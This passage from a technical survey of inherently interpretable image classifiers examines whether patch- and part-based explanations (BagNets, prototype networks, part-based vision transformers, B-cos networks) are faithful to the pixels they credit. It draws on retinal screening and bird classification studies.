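Isolation holds fully here, because the score of a finger patch depends only on its own pixels, and painting over the fish would not change it. But g learned to score fingers from thousands of photographs in which a fish was nearby, and its weights now encode that association. The patch would add the same evidence for a tench even if the hand held a carp or were empty.

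Fingers and scales appear together so often that the data barely determine how to divide the score between them. The additive models of house prices and brain scans had the same problem, since their functions absorbed the effects of correlated features. The heatmap correctly shows which regions raised the score, but a user who reads it as a map of where the fish is will be wrong.

Scoring each patch in isolation does make shortcuts easy to find, and Brendel and Bethge's examples of errors are persuasive evidence of this. BagNet-33 and VGG-16 both classified a photograph of a cleaver as "Granny Smith", a green apple. The top BagNet patches showed the curved green edges of cucumber pieces, which look like apples when nothing else is visible. Large letters on a miniskirt led to the label "book jacket", because the model identifies book jackets mainly by text. With a network that can use the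 whole image, a hot spot over the cucumber might have reflected anything in the picture.

### Padding, normalization and rounding

The receptive field describes only how the image affects a patch's score through the chain of filters. A careful audit also has to check what else the network computes from the image.

Many convolutional networks add padding, a border of zeros, around a picture. berenslab's *BagNets v2*, a revised implementation of the model, does this partly to reduce artefacts in retinal photographs, where the black surround resembles zeros. A patch at the edge includes some of the padding, which gives g some information about the patch's position, so moving the patch elsewhere in the picture may change its score. Padding adds no information about the content of other patches.

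Normalization is the more serious candidate for letting patches affect one another. Normalizing the input is harmless, because it subtracts and divides by the same constants for every photograph. Inside the network, however, batch normalization rescales values by their mean and spread. During training it computes these statistics over all positions in all the images of the current batch, so every patch slightly affects every other. After training, the network uses stored averages instead, so patches no longer affect each other in this way.

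There is some evidence that networks exploit the statistics that batch normalization shares during training. In *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019), Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues trained a network to predict the features of one patch from those of others, encoding each patch separately. Batch normalization made their large models worse. They hypothesise that the shared statistics let the network bypass the limits on its receptive field and solve the task trivially. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) describes a similar shortcut in training tasks that compare the images within a batch.

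Batch statistics are less useful to a BagNet that learns from class labels, since the other images in the batch are drawn at random. Each image still contributes to the statistics, as one of 256 in Brendel and Bethge's batches and one of 8 in those used for the retinal models of Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues. A shortcut that relied on these statistics would fail at test time, when stored averages replace them, so the published accuracies do not depend on one. Switching to layer normalization, the obvious fix, could do more harm than the original problem. Layer normalization computes its statistics within a single example, so it was safe for Hénaff and colleagues, who treated each patch as a separate example. In a BagNet that receives the whole picture, layer normalization over all positions would connect the patches at test time as well as in training.

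Finally, the exactness of the sum depends on numerical precision. Some layers in the original BagNet-33 have weights close to zero, and rounding errors grow as they pass through these layers. The model's top prediction is correct for 66.7% of photographs in 32-bit precision but only 58.0% in the mixed precision common on newer hardware. The retrained version scores 65.5% in both. Rounding carries no information between patches, but a patch's measured contribution may differ from one machine to another.

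### Two exact maps of the same retina

Much of the later work on BagNets concerns images of the eye. Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, first appears as tiny bleeds and bulges scattered across a large image, which suits a model that adds up evidence from small patches.

Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues trained a BagNet-33 on retinal photographs and found that its heatmaps were cluttered, with many positive and negative scores in places of no clinical interest. They added a penalty to the loss,

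loss = classification loss + λ Σ |Aᵢ|,

where Aᵢ is the score of patch i and the sum runs over all patches and classes. The penalty makes every non-zero score cost something, so the model keeps only those that earn their place. Accuracy at detecting cases that need a referral fell from 93.6% to 92.8%, and the share of diseased eyes that the model caught fell from 77.9% to 75.0%. The maps changed far more. In 15 images annotated by an ophthalmologist, 22% of the patches with positive scores contained a lesion in the original model and 79% in the sparse one. When the ophthalmologist looked again at the few apparent false alarms, most turned out to be likely lesions that the first screening had missed.

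Both models are exact sums over isolated patches and have nearly the same accuracy, yet a doctor would draw different conclusions from their maps. Part of this identifiability problem comes from the last step, where class probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Adding 5 to a patch's scores for both "diseased" and "healthy" changes no prediction on any image, but makes the patch brighter on the disease map. The penalty discourages such additions by favoring short explanations, but the correct explanation may not be short.

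When assigning one of five disease grades, the sparse model graded none of the severe cases correctly and classed 95% of them as moderate. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues suspect that the design is poorly suited to the larger lesions of late disease. Patch size cannot fully explain the failure, because the model trained without the sparsity penalty used the same 33-pixel patches and graded 52% of the severe cases correctly. Severe cases made up about 3% of the images, so misgrading them may have added little to the sparse model's training loss.

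Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, tested a sparse BagNet on the harder problem of spotting even mild disease. It scored 90.6% on held-out images, against 91.4% for ResNet-50. On ten outside datasets, it ranged from 9 points ahead of ResNet-50 to 10 points behind. Of the regions the BagNet marked as suspicious, 94% contained annotated lesions, compared with 66% for a standard explanation method applied to ResNet-50.

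They also asked six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, to judge difficult images. The doctors were right 61% of the time alone, 76% with the model's prediction, and 79% when the display also boxed the highest-scoring patches. The boxes added little to overall accuracy but cut the average decision time from about 16 seconds to 12. On images that the model had misclassified, the boxes had no significant effect on accuracy in either direction, so the study gives no evidence that doctors used them to catch the model's mistakes.

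### Prototypes that match their pictures

A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what kind it is. Prototype networks are designed to add this information by comparing each location with stored examples, so that the explanation reads "this region looks like that one". ProtoPNet, the first of them, usually runs on a network such as ResNet-50. Each location on its map may correspond to a small square of the image, but the features there can draw on 427 pixels in each direction, so the cropped picture shown to the user can leave out much of what the network compared.

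Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024), in *This actually looks like that*, replaced the ResNet with a BagNet-33, which makes each prototype exactly 33 pixels wide. Their Proto-BagNet looks for drusen, fatty deposits under the retina, using five prototypes for diseased tissue and five for healthy. If d is the squared distance between a patch's features and a prototype, the similarity is

s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε)),

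with ε a tiny constant. It is large when d is near zero and fades towards zero as d grows. The model averages the five highest similarities for each prototype and credits the result only to that prototype's class.

An ophthalmologist who saw the five disease prototypes without context could describe each one, for instance as "soft drusen". All five came from regions with annotated drusen. The restriction lowered accuracy. The reported 96.8% on the 498 test images amounts to 16 errors, compared with 3 for ResNet-50 and 1 for ProtoPNet.

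To test faithfulness, Djoumessi and colleagues masked everything except the top five patches for each prototype. The model's ability to separate diseased from healthy images stayed the same to three decimal places. This result was almost guaranteed, because the surviving patches kept their pixels and hence their similarities to the prototypes. The test could fail only if the masking itself created something that resembled a prototype. A second experiment was a stronger test. When the researchers also masked the patches that matched disease prototypes, the predicted probability of drusen fell by 0.42 on average.

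Proto-BagNet also averages only the five highest similarities, so it is no longer a plain sum over patches. Each similarity is computed from one patch, but whether it counts depends on the rest of the image. Suppose the highest similarities are 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 5. The average of the first five is 7, to which the best patch contributes 9/5 = 1.8. If someone masks that patch, the sixth enters the average, which falls by only 0.8, to 6.2.

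Using small patches also leaves it unclear what a match means. Brendel and Bethge had criticised prototype networks because two images can have similar features without sharing anything a person would recognise. A BagNet specifies which region is compared, and the ophthalmologist's descriptions are encouraging, but the distance d is still measured in a space of 2,048 dimensions that nobody has labelled.

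### Attention on top of a BagNet

Large lesions are an obvious reason to let patches share information. Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025), in *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, do this by inserting a transformer module between the BagNet's features and its classifier. The module uses self-attention, which gives each position a mixture of the features at other positions, with weights that depend on the image. To limit computation, the module applies attention within windows, on both the full feature map and a half-resolution copy. A linear classifier then scores each position, and the logit is the average score, as before.

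The last two steps are still linear, so the heatmap adds up exactly to the prediction. But the design no longer guarantees that the maps are faithful and localized, with each point reflecting a local contribution, as Djoumessi and colleagues describe them. Their windows measure ten positions by ten. If patches start every eight pixels, one window spans 9 × 8 + 33 = 105 pixels and covers about ten times the area of a single patch. A window of the same size on the half-resolution copy spans about 185 pixels. The score drawn over one small patch can therefore contain evidence from anywhere in the window, as happens with attention in models that credit object parts.

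Their evidence shows that the maps highlight places that matter, which is a different property. On images with annotated lesions, the sparse hybrid's highlighted regions contained lesions more often than those of any rival, including the plain BagNet. In a second test, removing its top-ranked patches reduced confidence in a diagnosis of retinopathy faster than it did for the other models. Neither test masks a patch's surroundings to see whether the patch's own score changes. The additivity test with masks inside one window would answer the same question. The maps are probably local in the loose sense that a region's score reflects mostly that region and its neighbourhood, but how much comes from the neighbourhood is unknown.

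Mixing improved accuracy on one of the two tasks. The table shows results for grading diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration, which often involves larger lesions.

| Model | Parameters | Macular degeneration | Diabetic retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 16 million | 74.5% | 85.9% |
| BagNet-33 with attention | 63 million | 76.8% | 86.0% |
| BagNet-33 with attention and sparsity penalty | 63 million | 77.3% | 85.3% |
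| ResNet-50 | 24 million | 78.2% | 85.7% |

For retinopathy, the gain of 0.1 points amounts to about seven images in a test set of nearly 7,000, although agreement with the reference grades also rose, from 0.826 to 0.838. The sparse hybrid, which has the best maps, was less accurate than the plain BagNet. There was little reason to stop keeping the patches isolated on this task.

For macular degeneration, the hybrids gained two to three points, and an ordinary ResNet-50 did better still on accuracy, so wider context seems to help. But the attention module also nearly quadrupled the parameter count. Without a comparison against an equally large BagNet whose patches stay separate, we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from the mixing. *Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025), a later paper from the same group, attaches the class-evidence layer to standard convolutional networks,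 which keeps the sum but drops the small patches. Brendel and Bethge had designed BagNets to avoid such maps, arguing that when features come from the whole image, it is unclear how a point on the heatmap relates to the pixels beneath it.

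## Vision transformers that credit object parts

Part-based classifiers find the parts of an object, give each part a score for every class and add up the scores. They use larger units than 33-pixel squares because the features that identify a bird species, such as its beak, wing bars or legs, don't fit neatly into squares of that size. Most of the recent ones use a vision transformer, which has no small receptive field, so evidence for one part can affect another part's score.

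### How a wing gets its score

A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a token, a vector of several hundred numbers. It adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and comes to summarise the whole image. In each layer, self-attention mixes information from all the tokens into each one, whereas the BagNet hybrid applied self-attention only within windows. If the beak's token gives the wing a weight of 0.2, a fifth of what it receives comes from the wing. A standard transformer has twelve layers, and each layer after the first mixes tokens that are already mixtures. After the last layer, the beak's token still has the beak's position in the grid, but its content can come from anywhere on the bird.

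Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024), in *PDiscoFormer*, start from DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on unlabelled photographs, and keep nearly all of it frozen. Their model learns one reference vector for each part and one for the background, and assigns each patch to the vector that its token most resembles. It pools the tokens of each part, rescales the result and applies a linear classifier, which gives the part's scores yᵏ for all the species. The final scores are the average over the K parts:

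y = (y¹ + y² + … + yᴷ) / K.

The model learns parts from species labels, without part labels, using penalties that favour connected regions and a consistent division. With sixteen parts it distinguishes several areas of the wing, while with four it groups the beak and the legs into one part. Some of the penalties also discourage two parts from sharing a patch, which Aniraj and colleagues describe as reducing leakage, but they don't control what the patch's token contains by the time the model pools it.

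ProtoViT, a prototype network that Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) present in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, has ten prototypes for each species, each made of up to four neighbouring patches from a training photograph. The model searches a new image for patches with similar features and adds up the similarities. Before the comparison, it subtracts the class token, a summary of the whole image, from every patch token to bring out what is particular to the patch. This step builds information about the whole image into every patch's features, in addition to what attention brings in. Accuracy dropped substantially when Ma and colleagues left the class token out.

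Ma and colleagues acknowledged that attention blends patches, so they used an existing benchmark that tests whether a prototype's match changes when pixels outside its region are altered. The strength of ProtoViT's matches changed by 2.9%, compared with 23.7% for ProtoPNet on a convolutional network. They concluded that ProtoViT was at least as robust as its convolutional rivals, whose receptive fields also cover the whole image. However, a match can still depend on the rest of the image being present even if it changes little when pixels there are altered.

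### The isolation audit

Tomczyk and colleagues tested that dependence in trained classifiers by sending each region that an explanation credits through the transformer with its own copy of the class token and no other patches. The beak's tokens, for example, could not attend to patches outside the beak. The researchers measured accuracy under this restriction, then retrained each model's last layers and classifier under the same restriction and measured accuracy again.

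They also measured leakage by editing pixels. Let eₙ(x) be the evidence that a model reports for region n of image x. Let xₙ be the image with every other region removed, and x₋ₙ the image with only region n removed. Then

cross-part conflation = Σ |eₙ(xₙ) − eₙ(x)| / Σ |eₙ(x)|

retained evidence = Σ |eₙ(x₋ₙ)| / Σ |eₙ(x)|.

Suppose a model credits a beak with 6 and a wing with 4. With everything else removed, the beak scores 4 and the wing 3, so the conflation is (2 + 1)/10, or 30%. If the beak still scores 5 and the wing 3 after someone paints over each part, the retained evidence is (5 + 3)/10, or 80%. An isolated model has zero conflation, but it can retain a little evidence because a painted-over region may still resemble something.

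The table shows results on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, where random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. Besides the models already described, the table includes ProtoPFormer, another prototype model for transformers, and a 2025 model by Zhu and colleagues. For the last two columns, the mean colour replaced the removed pixels.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, isolated | Accuracy, retrained | Conflation | Retained evidence |
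|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 20.7% | 85.6% |

### Unfamiliar input or evidence from elsewhere

A model that fails on isolated parts may have lost evidence it relied on, or it may be reacting to an input unlike anything in its training. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) showed that blacking out pixels can bias such tests, and that transformers allow more natural removal because they can process an image with patches missing. The audit therefore drops tokens. Still, a model trained on full grids of patches has never had to classify a bird from only a few.

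Unfamiliar input probably explains much of ProtoViT's fall to 0.7%. When a region is processed in isolation, the class token summarises only a few patches, so subtracting it from those patches leaves features quite unlike those the prototypes came from. The result also rose to 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues used their own object parts as ProtoViT's regions. A result that depends so heavily on the choice of region is a poor measure of how much a model leaks. Tomczyk and colleagues cite the 44.8% as evidence that the collapse is not an artefact, and it is still a loss of 38 points.

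The same model's conflation of 9.8% may err in the other direction, making its parts look more isolated than they are. ProtoViT scores patches by similarity, and similarities can all be high. Suppose a beak scores 0.90 for the right species and 0.88 for a rival, and removing the rest of the bird lowers the first score to 0.85 but leaves the second unchanged. The score for the right species has fallen by less than 6%, but the rival's is now higher. Adding a positive constant to all of a model's scores would lower its conflation without making any part more isolated.

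PDiscoFormer lost 33 points of accuracy when its parts were isolated and regained 29 through retraining. Its parts evidently contain enough information to identify most of the birds, but the original model may not have used it. During retraining, a model can adapt to short inputs and also learn to use local details it didn't need when the whole bird was available. The final accuracy doesn't show how much of the recovery came from each.

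Retraining also adjusts layers that PDiscoFormer originally kept frozen, which can help for reasons unrelated to leakage. On photographs of aircraft, the retrained model scored 84.7% in isolation, far above the original's 50.6% with full attention. The remaining gap of 3.7 points on birds may therefore understate how much isolation lowers this design's score. A fairer comparison would also retrain the same layers with full attention.

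Retained evidence is the most convincing sign that these models rely on leakage. The test covers one part of the bird with a flat colour and leaves the rest intact, so most of the input is familiar. PDiscoFormer still gave the covered part 66% of its original evidence, and the other models in the table kept between 82% and 86%. The isolated model that Tomczyk and colleagues built kept only 5.9%, so the flat colour itself explains little of the retained evidence. When they blurred the part instead, PDiscoFormer's evidence for it rose to 108% of the original. The isolated model kept 19%, plausibly because a blurred wing still has a colour.

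### Leakage before any training on birds

PDiscoFormer's network was nearly frozen while it trained on species, which suggests that much of the mixing was already there. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested this in a range of pretrained networks. Four of the five researchers had built PDiscoFormer, so they were also questioning their own earlier design. Metonymy is a figure of speech in which one thing stands for another connected with it, as the features at a bird's head can stand for the whole bird.

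They compared two ways of extracting a part's features. Late masking runs the whole image through the network and then averages the tokens at the part's position, which is roughly what PDiscoFormer does. Early masking blocks attention between parts in every layer, so a part's features come only from its own pixels. They then trained a linear classifier on each part's features to predict attributes of all the parts, such as the colour of the wing or the shape of the beak.

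Part specificity is the difference between how well the right part predicts an attribute and how well the wrong parts do:

specificity = (precision from the matching part) − (average precision from the other parts).

If wing features predict wing attributes with a precision of 0.40 and features from other parts predict them with a precision of 0.38, the specificity is 0.02. A low value doesn't prove leakage, because a black head is good evidence for black wings even when only the head is visible. Early masking removes leakage but keeps these real correlations, so the gap between the two methods measures leakage.

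The table gives results for birds and celebrity faces. DINOv1 to DINOv3 learned from unlabelled images, CLIP from matching images to captions, and MAE from filling in hidden patches.

| Network | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv1 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
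| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

On faces, early masking multiplied specificity by 4 to 15. The gain on birds was smaller, from 1.2 times for MAE to 3.7 times for DINOv3, so the roughly threefold increase that Aniraj and colleagues mention is near the top of the range. They suggest that the colours of a bird's head and wings are more strongly correlated than wearing a hat and smiling are. If so, even perfectly isolated features of the head would predict a good deal about the wings, whatever the model's architecture.

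Networks trained to keep information local did only somewhat better. The best late-masking score on faces was 0.094, from SAM, a network trained to outline objects. This is still far below every early-masking score. These experiments show that information about other parts is present in a simple form, but whether a classifier uses it depends on how the classifier learns.

### What fine-tuning adds

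Tomczyk and colleagues measured that learning most directly. They used the largest DINOv2 model to classify birds by comparing parts with prototypes. They then fine-tuned the last 4 of its 40 layers for ten passes through the training photographs, once with full attention and once with the parts isolated. Faithfulness in the table is the rank correlation between the contribution the model assigns to each part and the effect of removing that part from the image.

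| Version | Accuracy | Conflation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, full attention | 89.9% | 8.2% | 0.53 |
| Frozen, isolated | 89.2% | 0.0% | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned, full attention | 92.6% | 20.4% | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned, isolated | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.90 |

As conflation rose under full attention, the contributions became less accurate at predicting the effect of removing a part. Both versions gained 2.7 points of accuracy from fine-tuning, so full attention stayed 0.7 points ahead, and the extra mixing apparently helped very little. The loss doesn't distinguish between evidence in the wing's own pixels and evidence about the wing that attention has brought from elsewhere, so training used whichever was easier to reach.

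The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the fine-tuned versions also have better-defined parts and extra terms for pairs of parts. But these additions left faithfulness unchanged at 0.85 under isolation, so they are unlikely to explain the fall to 0.31.

The frozen models lost only 0.7 points under isolation, although none of the transformer's layers had adapted to it. DINOv2 can evidently produce useful features from a few patches, provided that the classifier is trained on such features. PDiscoFormer uses a smaller version of DINOv2, so its fall to 55.9% probably came less from the network failing on unfamiliar, short inputs than from its classifier having been trained on mixed features.

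### Separate streams and pair terms

IsoPartFormer is the isolated, fine-tuned model in the last row. It separates the object from the background and divides it into six parts. Each part then goes through the transformer separately, with positions measured from the part's centre so that its location in the photograph doesn't matter. The early layers are frozen, and the last ones are fine-tuned only on isolated parts.

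Some evidence lies in combinations, such as a pale head with dark wings. For each of the 15 pairs of parts, IsoPartFormer takes the two sets of tokens from the frozen layers and lets them attend to each other in the last layers. The result is a separate term, and the terms for the single parts stay as they were. The logit of class c is

z_c = Σ s·w_k·(cos(f_k, P_ck) − 1) + Σ (s′/|E|)·(cos(f_uv, Q_c,uv) − 1),

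where the first sum runs over parts and the second over pairs. The features of part k are f_k, and P_ck is the prototype of that part for class c. The pair features f_uv and pair prototypes Q_c,uv play the same roles. The cosine is 1 for a perfect match, so each term is a deduction for a poor one. The weight w_k is the share of the object's area that the part covers, |E| is the number of pairs, and s and s′ are learned scales. Pair terms raised accuracy by 0.8 points overall and by 2.9 points on the quarter of images where single parts were most ambiguous.

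In the main comparison, IsoPartFormer's claimed contributions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effects of removing parts, while no rival scored above 0.34. A high value is nearly guaranteed in an isolated sum, because removing a part can change only its own term and the five pair terms that include it. Tomczyk and colleagues also ran a more informative swap test, in which they replaced one part with the same part from an image of another class. On the fine-grained datasets, that part's term then pointed to the new class in 57% to 80% of cases and to the original class in at most 0.5%. The other parts' terms changed by at most 0.044.

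A part's contribution can change when other parts of the object do, although Tomczyk and colleagues say that every term depends only on the patches to which it is credited. Once the part boundaries are fixed, each cosine depends only on its own part, but it is weighted by that part's share of the object's patches. If a wing covers 100 of a bird's 500 patches, its weight is 0.2. If a branch then hides a tail of 100 patches, the weight rises to 0.25, and the wing's contribution grows by a quarter without any change to the wing. The step that finds the parts also uses features of the whole object, so altering the tail could move the wing's boundary.

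The pair terms have the same ambiguity as interaction terms in additive models, which can absorb the effects of single features. A pair term for beak and wing can use all the information in the beak, so it can repeat evidence that the beak's own term already contains. Training encourages this repetition because each term is trained to identify the species on its own as well as in the sum. A large pair contribution therefore doesn't show that the combination mattered.

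Isolation makes IsoPartFormer's contributions respond to the right pixels, with a small loss of accuracy. On birds, aircraft and cars, the loss was between 0.7 and 3.2 points, depending on the dataset and the size of the transformer. Across eleven datasets, IsoPartFormer averaged 94.3% with a much larger transformer than the best full-attention rival, which averaged 93.7%. With a transformer of the same size as the rival's, it averaged 93.0%.

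The benefit to human readers is less clear. Tomczyk and colleagues asked 33 people to pick the true species from four candidates using different models' explanations. Participants chose correctly 43.4% of the time with IsoPartFormer, 39.4% with ProtoViT and 25.3% with PDiscoFormer. The researchers report only the difference between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer as significant. ProtoViT's explanations were nearly as useful for this task despite their leakage, which fits the distinction between faithful and merely plausible explanations.

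### Masks that have to grow

IsoPartFormer determines its parts before it learns to classify. Aniraj and colleagues instead trained both steps together, so that errors in predicting attributes could be used to improve the parts. Their first stage uses features of the whole image to draw a mask for each part. The second stage uses early masking and encodes each part again from its own patches. Training the stages together is difficult because a patch is either in a mask or out of it, and gradient descent requires quantities that can change gradually.

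They tried three solutions. Soft masks give each patch a degree of membership, which training can adjust, but patches with low membership still contribute a little. Hard masks round the membership to yes or no. This stops the leakage but also blocks most of the signal that could tell a mask to grow. The straight-through method computes the output with hard masks and the gradient with soft ones:

H = stop(H_hard) + H_soft − stop(H_soft).

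Here "stop" marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. The soft terms cancel in the output, leaving H_hard, while the gradient comes only from H_soft.

They tested the masks on chest X-rays in which radiologists had outlined the signs of disease. The score is the share of cases in which the part that most strongly predicts a disease overlaps the outlined area. The one-stage model, which uses late masking, scored 0.58. The two-stage model scored 0.56 with hard masks, 0.28 with soft masks, and 0.76 with hard masks and straight-through gradients.

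In every version except the straight-through one, the masks often shrank to cover only the left lung, which may explain the gap between 0.28 and 0.76. Aniraj and colleagues argue that when information leaks between regions, a small mask can be enough to predict the disease, so training does not push it to grow. Soft and straight-through masks get their gradients from the same source but differ in whether the prediction can use patches outside the part. The gap is therefore strong evidence that a slight leak in the forward computation can spoil the parts a model learns.

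But the score counts any overlap, even a single pixel, and the straight-through method produced the largest masks, so some of its advantage may come from covering more of the chest. A cleaner comparison kept the masks and the pretrained X-ray network fixed and varied only the timing of the masking. Early masking raised the score from 0.53 to 0.62, an improvement that mask size can't explain. Soft masks did better on faces, where they matched the straight-through method's part specificity of 0.167, although the parts they found were less accurate.

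The isolated second stage was worse at predicting disease from X-rays, scoring 81.0 against 87.6 for the one-stage model on a measure where 100 is perfect. The gap was 8.5 points on faces and only 0.5 on birds. Adding the scores of both stages gave 88.4 on the X-rays, and Aniraj and colleagues suggest that this lets practitioners have both accuracy and strictly local reasoning. However, the combined score includes first-stage evidence that can come from anywhere in the image, so a doctor who reads only the isolated contributions would miss part of what produced the score.

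### Patch scores that the loss leaves open

As a shortcut that needs no special architecture, many researchers take an ordinary vision transformer's classifier, which normally reads only the class token, and apply it to each patch token. This gives a map of scores for a class such as "elephant", which are expected to be highest on the elephant. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, checked this expectation in dozens of trained models by comparing the average score on the object with the average score on the background.

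A model counts as aligned if the object scores higher in at least two-thirds of images, inverted if it does so in fewer than a third, and unexplainable in between. With a standard transformer, ViT-B/16, the object scored higher in 98.4% of images, and the model classified 91.2% of them correctly. With the same architecture but a different optimisation method, the object scored higher in only 6.4%, yet accuracy was 92.4%. One large DINOv2 model was unexplainable, at 41.1%, with an accuracy of 93.2%. All the models trained to match images with captions, including CLIP, were inverted.

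The training data and the random starting weights also matter. Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial images in which an object patch sits in random noise. The relative strength of object and noise affected how likely each pattern was, but didn't determine which one appeared. In one setting, three runs that differed only in their random seed produced one aligned model, one inverted model and one uninformative model.

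A theorem about a toy transformer shows how this is possible. The image is a row of patches, one of which holds the object. For a given class, let rₙ measure how strongly patch n resembles that class, and let v be the sum of all the rₙ. One attention layer adds αv to every token, where α is a fixed number in the layer's weights. The classifier divides by α, takes the logarithm and adds a constant β for the class. The class token starts at zero, so its score is

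log(αv/α) + β = log(v) + β,

in which α has disappeared. These scores give the best possible classifier for the task. A patch token starts at rₙ, so its score is

log((rₙ + αv)/α) + β = log(rₙ/α + v) + β,

and here α remains.

Suppose the object patch has r = 6 and two background patches have r = 1 each, so v = 8. With α = 1, the numbers inside the logarithm are 14 for the object and 9 for each background patch, and the map is aligned. With α = −1, they are 2 and 7, and the map is inverted. With α = 100, they are 8.06 and 8.01, and the map is almost blank. The class token's number is 8 in every case, so the predictions and the loss are identical. Schaffer and colleagues prove that the map is aligned on average for every positive α and inverted on average for every α ≤ −1, as long as the object's distribution differs from the background's.

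The toy model has a single layer, and its patch scores don't affect the loss. The theorem can't predict which pattern a real network will learn. PDiscoFormer also has an advantage over a model read through this shortcut, because its part scores enter the average that produces the prediction. Training therefore constrains their total, but not how it is divided among the parts. As long as every token can carry evidence from the whole bird, the model could score the beak 8 and the wing 2, or the reverse, and make the same prediction.

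## Sums whose weights or selections depend on the whole input

A part's contribution can also depend on evidence from elsewhere in the input through its weight. Suppose a model scores a bird's wing from the wing's own pixels but computes the weight on that score from the whole photograph. If the beak shows that the bird is a gull, the model can put most of the weight on whichever part looks like a gull's. The wing's score still depends only on the wing, but its contribution, the score times the weight, also depends on the beak. In some designs, a network that takes the whole input also selects which parts enter the sum.

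### Self-explaining neural networks

The self-explaining neural network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola computes

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

Here hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present, and θᵢ(x) is its weight for this input. In a table, the concepts can be the columns. For images, the model learns the concepts with a network that takes the whole image as input. Training rewards concepts that are mostly inactive and that allow the image to be reconstructed. People interpret a concept by looking at the training images in which it is strongest. In a model of handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens.

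As Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warned, the form guarantees little without constraints on the weights. In a table where x₁ is never zero, for instance, any function f fits the form if θ₁(x) = f(x)/x₁ and all other weights are zero. Their remedy is a stability penalty, which they multiply by a strength λ and add to the training loss:

penalty = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖.

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score changes with each input, and Jₕ(x) lists the same for each concept. If the weights stay constant near x, the two terms are equal and the penalty is zero.

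The penalty can differ between true and false weights in some cases where their prediction error is the same. In the earlier example of y = x₁ + 3x₂, the false weights of 7 and 0 fitted a data point as well as the true weights of 1 and 3. If a model has learned the rule, its output changes at rates of 1 and 3 with respect to x₁ and x₂. The penalty is therefore zero for the true weights and about 6.7, the length of the vector (−6, 3), for the false ones.

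But the weights describe only the effects of small changes in the inputs. Suppose f = max(x₁, x₂), with a weight of 1 on the larger input and 0 on the smaller. The penalty is zero everywhere except at ties. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the contributions are 3 and 0, which suggests that lowering x₁ to 1 would lower the score by 2. The score falls by only 1, because the weight moves to x₂. The coefficient of x₁ depends on x₂, so isolation fails even when the penalty is zero.

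In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments, the penalty made the weights more stable and reduced accuracy only slightly. Their digit model scored 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at its strongest setting.

The penalty does not control what the concepts contain. If h₁ computes the entire score and θ₁ is always 1, the penalty is zero and the explanation is empty. The penalty also doesn't stop a concept from changing abruptly, since the formal requirement only limits how fast the weights change relative to the concepts. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) tested this on a digit model with twelve concepts. Small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture of a 9 moved its concepts close to those of a 2, although the two versions of the 9 still looked alike. The concepts of such altered digits were closer to those of the wrong class than the concepts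 of natural digits usually are to those of other digits in their own class.

### Exact sums over pixels and patches

B-cos networks, which Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced in 2022, apply input-dependent weights to the pixels themselves. Each unit has a weight vector w of length 1 and computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1),

where B is a fixed number above 1. The second factor shrinks the output when the input points in a different direction from w, so training pushes the weights to line up with patterns in the images. For any given image, the whole network reduces to one linear function, f(x) = W(x)x, and the contribution of a pixel is its value times its weight.

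The pixels are unmixed, but their weights depend on other pixels. Suppose a unit has B = 2 and w = (0.6, 0.8), and its two input pixels have values 3 and 4. The cosine is 1, so the output is 5 and the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the second pixel to 0 lowers the cosine to 0.6 and the output to 1.08. The output drops by 3.92, more than the 3.2 credited to the second pixel, because the contribution of the unchanged first pixel also falls from 1.8 to 1.08.

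*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) changes the transformer instead. In its Hindered Transformer, patches do not attend to one another. Only the class token collects information from them, and no nonlinear layer processes it afterwards, so the logit is an exact sum over patches. Each patch's features stay local, apart from a pooling step that averages neighbouring patches in blocks of four.

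The attention weights still depend on the whole picture, because they must sum to 1. Suppose the raw attention strengths of a wing and a beak are 3 and 1, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the picture also contains a branch with strength 4, the wing's weight falls to 0.375, and its contribution halves without any change to the wing. In later layers, the class token that sets these strengths already contains information from every patch.

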